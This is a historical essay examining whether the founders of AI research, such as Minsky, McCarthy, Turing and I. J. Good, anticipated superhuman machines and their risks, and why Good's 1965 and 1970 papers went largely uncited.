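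Minsky and McCarthy both expected machines to surpass people. They are two of the four people usually considered the founders of the field, along with Newell and Simon, so the claim that the founders "mostly" did not expect this is hard to defend. Turing had also said in 1951 that machines would surpass people. At RAND, Fred Gruenberger suggested in 1962 that researchers should aim for a chess program that "plays better than any man could". *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a reply by Minsky's MIT colleague Papert, has a section of about a page headed "Superhuman Intelligence".

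The idea of self-improving machines is older than Good's version of the argument. Bostrom quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which the organisers said they would try to find out how to make machines "improve themselves". The General Problem Solver was also supposed to improve itself. But a self-improving program may still be far less intelligent than its programmers, so these plans do not show that anyone was thinking about machines more intelligent than humans.

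A list of exceptions also cannot show how common they were. The timeline by lukeprog has seven entries from 1951 to 1982. Three are Good's, one is Turing's, and the other three belong to the novelists Jones and Ryan, and to Cade and Lukasiewicz, none of whom was a pioneer of AI. On this evidence Bostrom seems to be right about the silence. But the timeline, which lukeprog calls incomplete, omits what Minsky wrote in 1966 and what McCarthy thought in 1972, so it makes the pioneers seem more silent than they were.

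Bostrom's claim about risk is too strong, at least for the years after 1965. Minsky warned the Pentagon, the group at Villa Serbelloni listed dangers, and about half of the experts in Michie's poll would not call the risk of a take-over negligible. This was more than lip service, although answering a brief questionnaire does not prove that anybody had thought seriously about the risk.

His claim fits the period from 1956 to 1965 better. Wiener and Good warned of danger then, but neither was at the centre of the new field. Simon and Minsky, two of its founders, contributed to *Computers and the World of the Future*, a volume from the early 1960s about the effects of computing on society. The founders therefore did discuss consequences in general, but they said much less about machines that might escape human control.

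### How few people cited Good

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI researchers cited the 1965 paper in its first decades. A current total would not help much, because interest in the subject later grew enormously and most of the citations could be recent. There are few early traces of the paper. Clarke quoted Good in *Playboy* in 1968, Michie assigned the paper in 1972, and Lukasiewicz echoed its opening sentence in 1974. Of the three, only Michie, a friend of Good's, was an AI researcher.

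The 1970 paper, in which Good asked for an association to study the ultraintelligent machine, drew even less response. In 2012, a contributor to an online discussion remarked that a new article, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", would be the first to cite the paper for what it said about machine superintelligence. This is one person's impression, and an obscure earlier citation may exist. But if it is roughly right, Good's proposal went almost unnoticed for 42 years, while historians cited the paper for its paragraph on Colossus.

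### Why the subject got so little attention

A researcher could easily have the idea of machines beyond human level without reading Good's paper, as Minsky apparently did. Researchers who neglected the paper may therefore still have considered the idea.

Good's choice of publications partly explains why his papers were neglected. Few AI researchers would have come across the 1970 paper in a journal of environmental studies. *Advances in Computers*, which printed the 1965 paper, was less obscure. Its first volume contained Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's report on machine translation, which Dreyfus quoted in 1965. Readers of the annual could have found Good's argument too, but only by noticing one paragraph in a chapter mostly about neurons and meaning.

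Good's theory of the brain probably put off some other AI pioneers. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, contrasts two rival approaches to AI. Simon and Newell took the first, writing programs that manipulated symbols, while Good's paper belongs mainly to the second. Researchers writing programs to prove theorems could reasonably have skipped his twenty pages on cell assemblies.

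This does not explain why such a person would overlook machines beyond human level. If anything, symbolic programs make self-improvement easier to imagine than partly random networks do, as Minsky's 1966 article suggests.

Fear of losing money could explain why researchers were silent about danger, and Powell thinks it influenced those at Villa Serbelloni. But it is a poor explanation for their silence about machines surpassing people, since a laboratory may attract more money by promising a machine better than any person at everything than by promising one as good as a person. Simon was evidently not afraid to make bold promises. In Britain, funding became a serious worry only with the Lighthill review, too late to explain the previous fifteen years of silence. Minsky was also willing to warn the Pentagon, his field's main funder.

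Slow progress explains more of the silence after the early 1970s. Many early programs searched through possibilities, and Bostrom gives an example of why this failed on harder problems. In a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a program looking for a five-line proof has to try at most 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. For a fifty-line proof, the number is 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need nearly three billion billion years to try them all.

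Researchers who could not get past this obstacle had little reason to plan for a machine that surpassed everyone. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Dreyfus's 1972 book wrote that AI had been through "a sober process of realizing that human beings are cleverer than it supposed". Dreyfus replied in a letter to the magazine that not everybody had become sober, since Simon was still boasting. And before 1965, many researchers thought success was near, so slow progress could hardly have kept them from thinking about what would follow it.

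The most likely explanation for the pioneers' silence about ultraintelligent machines in those early years is that they were busy answering critics, who kept telling them that no machine could ever do some particular thing. The researchers wrote programs to prove the critics wrong, and for that the programs only had to match human ability, not exceed it. Feigenbaum and Feldman's milestone fits this explanation well, but the explanation is hard to test because people seldom record why they did not think of something.

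Disappointment later made ambitious talk embarrassing as well. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, who complained that concern for "respectability" had discouraged his colleagues from trying to build machines with human-level intelligence. Researchers who avoided that subject were even less likely to write about machines that far surpassed people. Funding for AI fell from the mid-1970s, and the field was out of fashion until the early 1980s. Good had hoped that people would finish discussing the safeguards by 1980, but the downturn made that a poor time to raise the subject.
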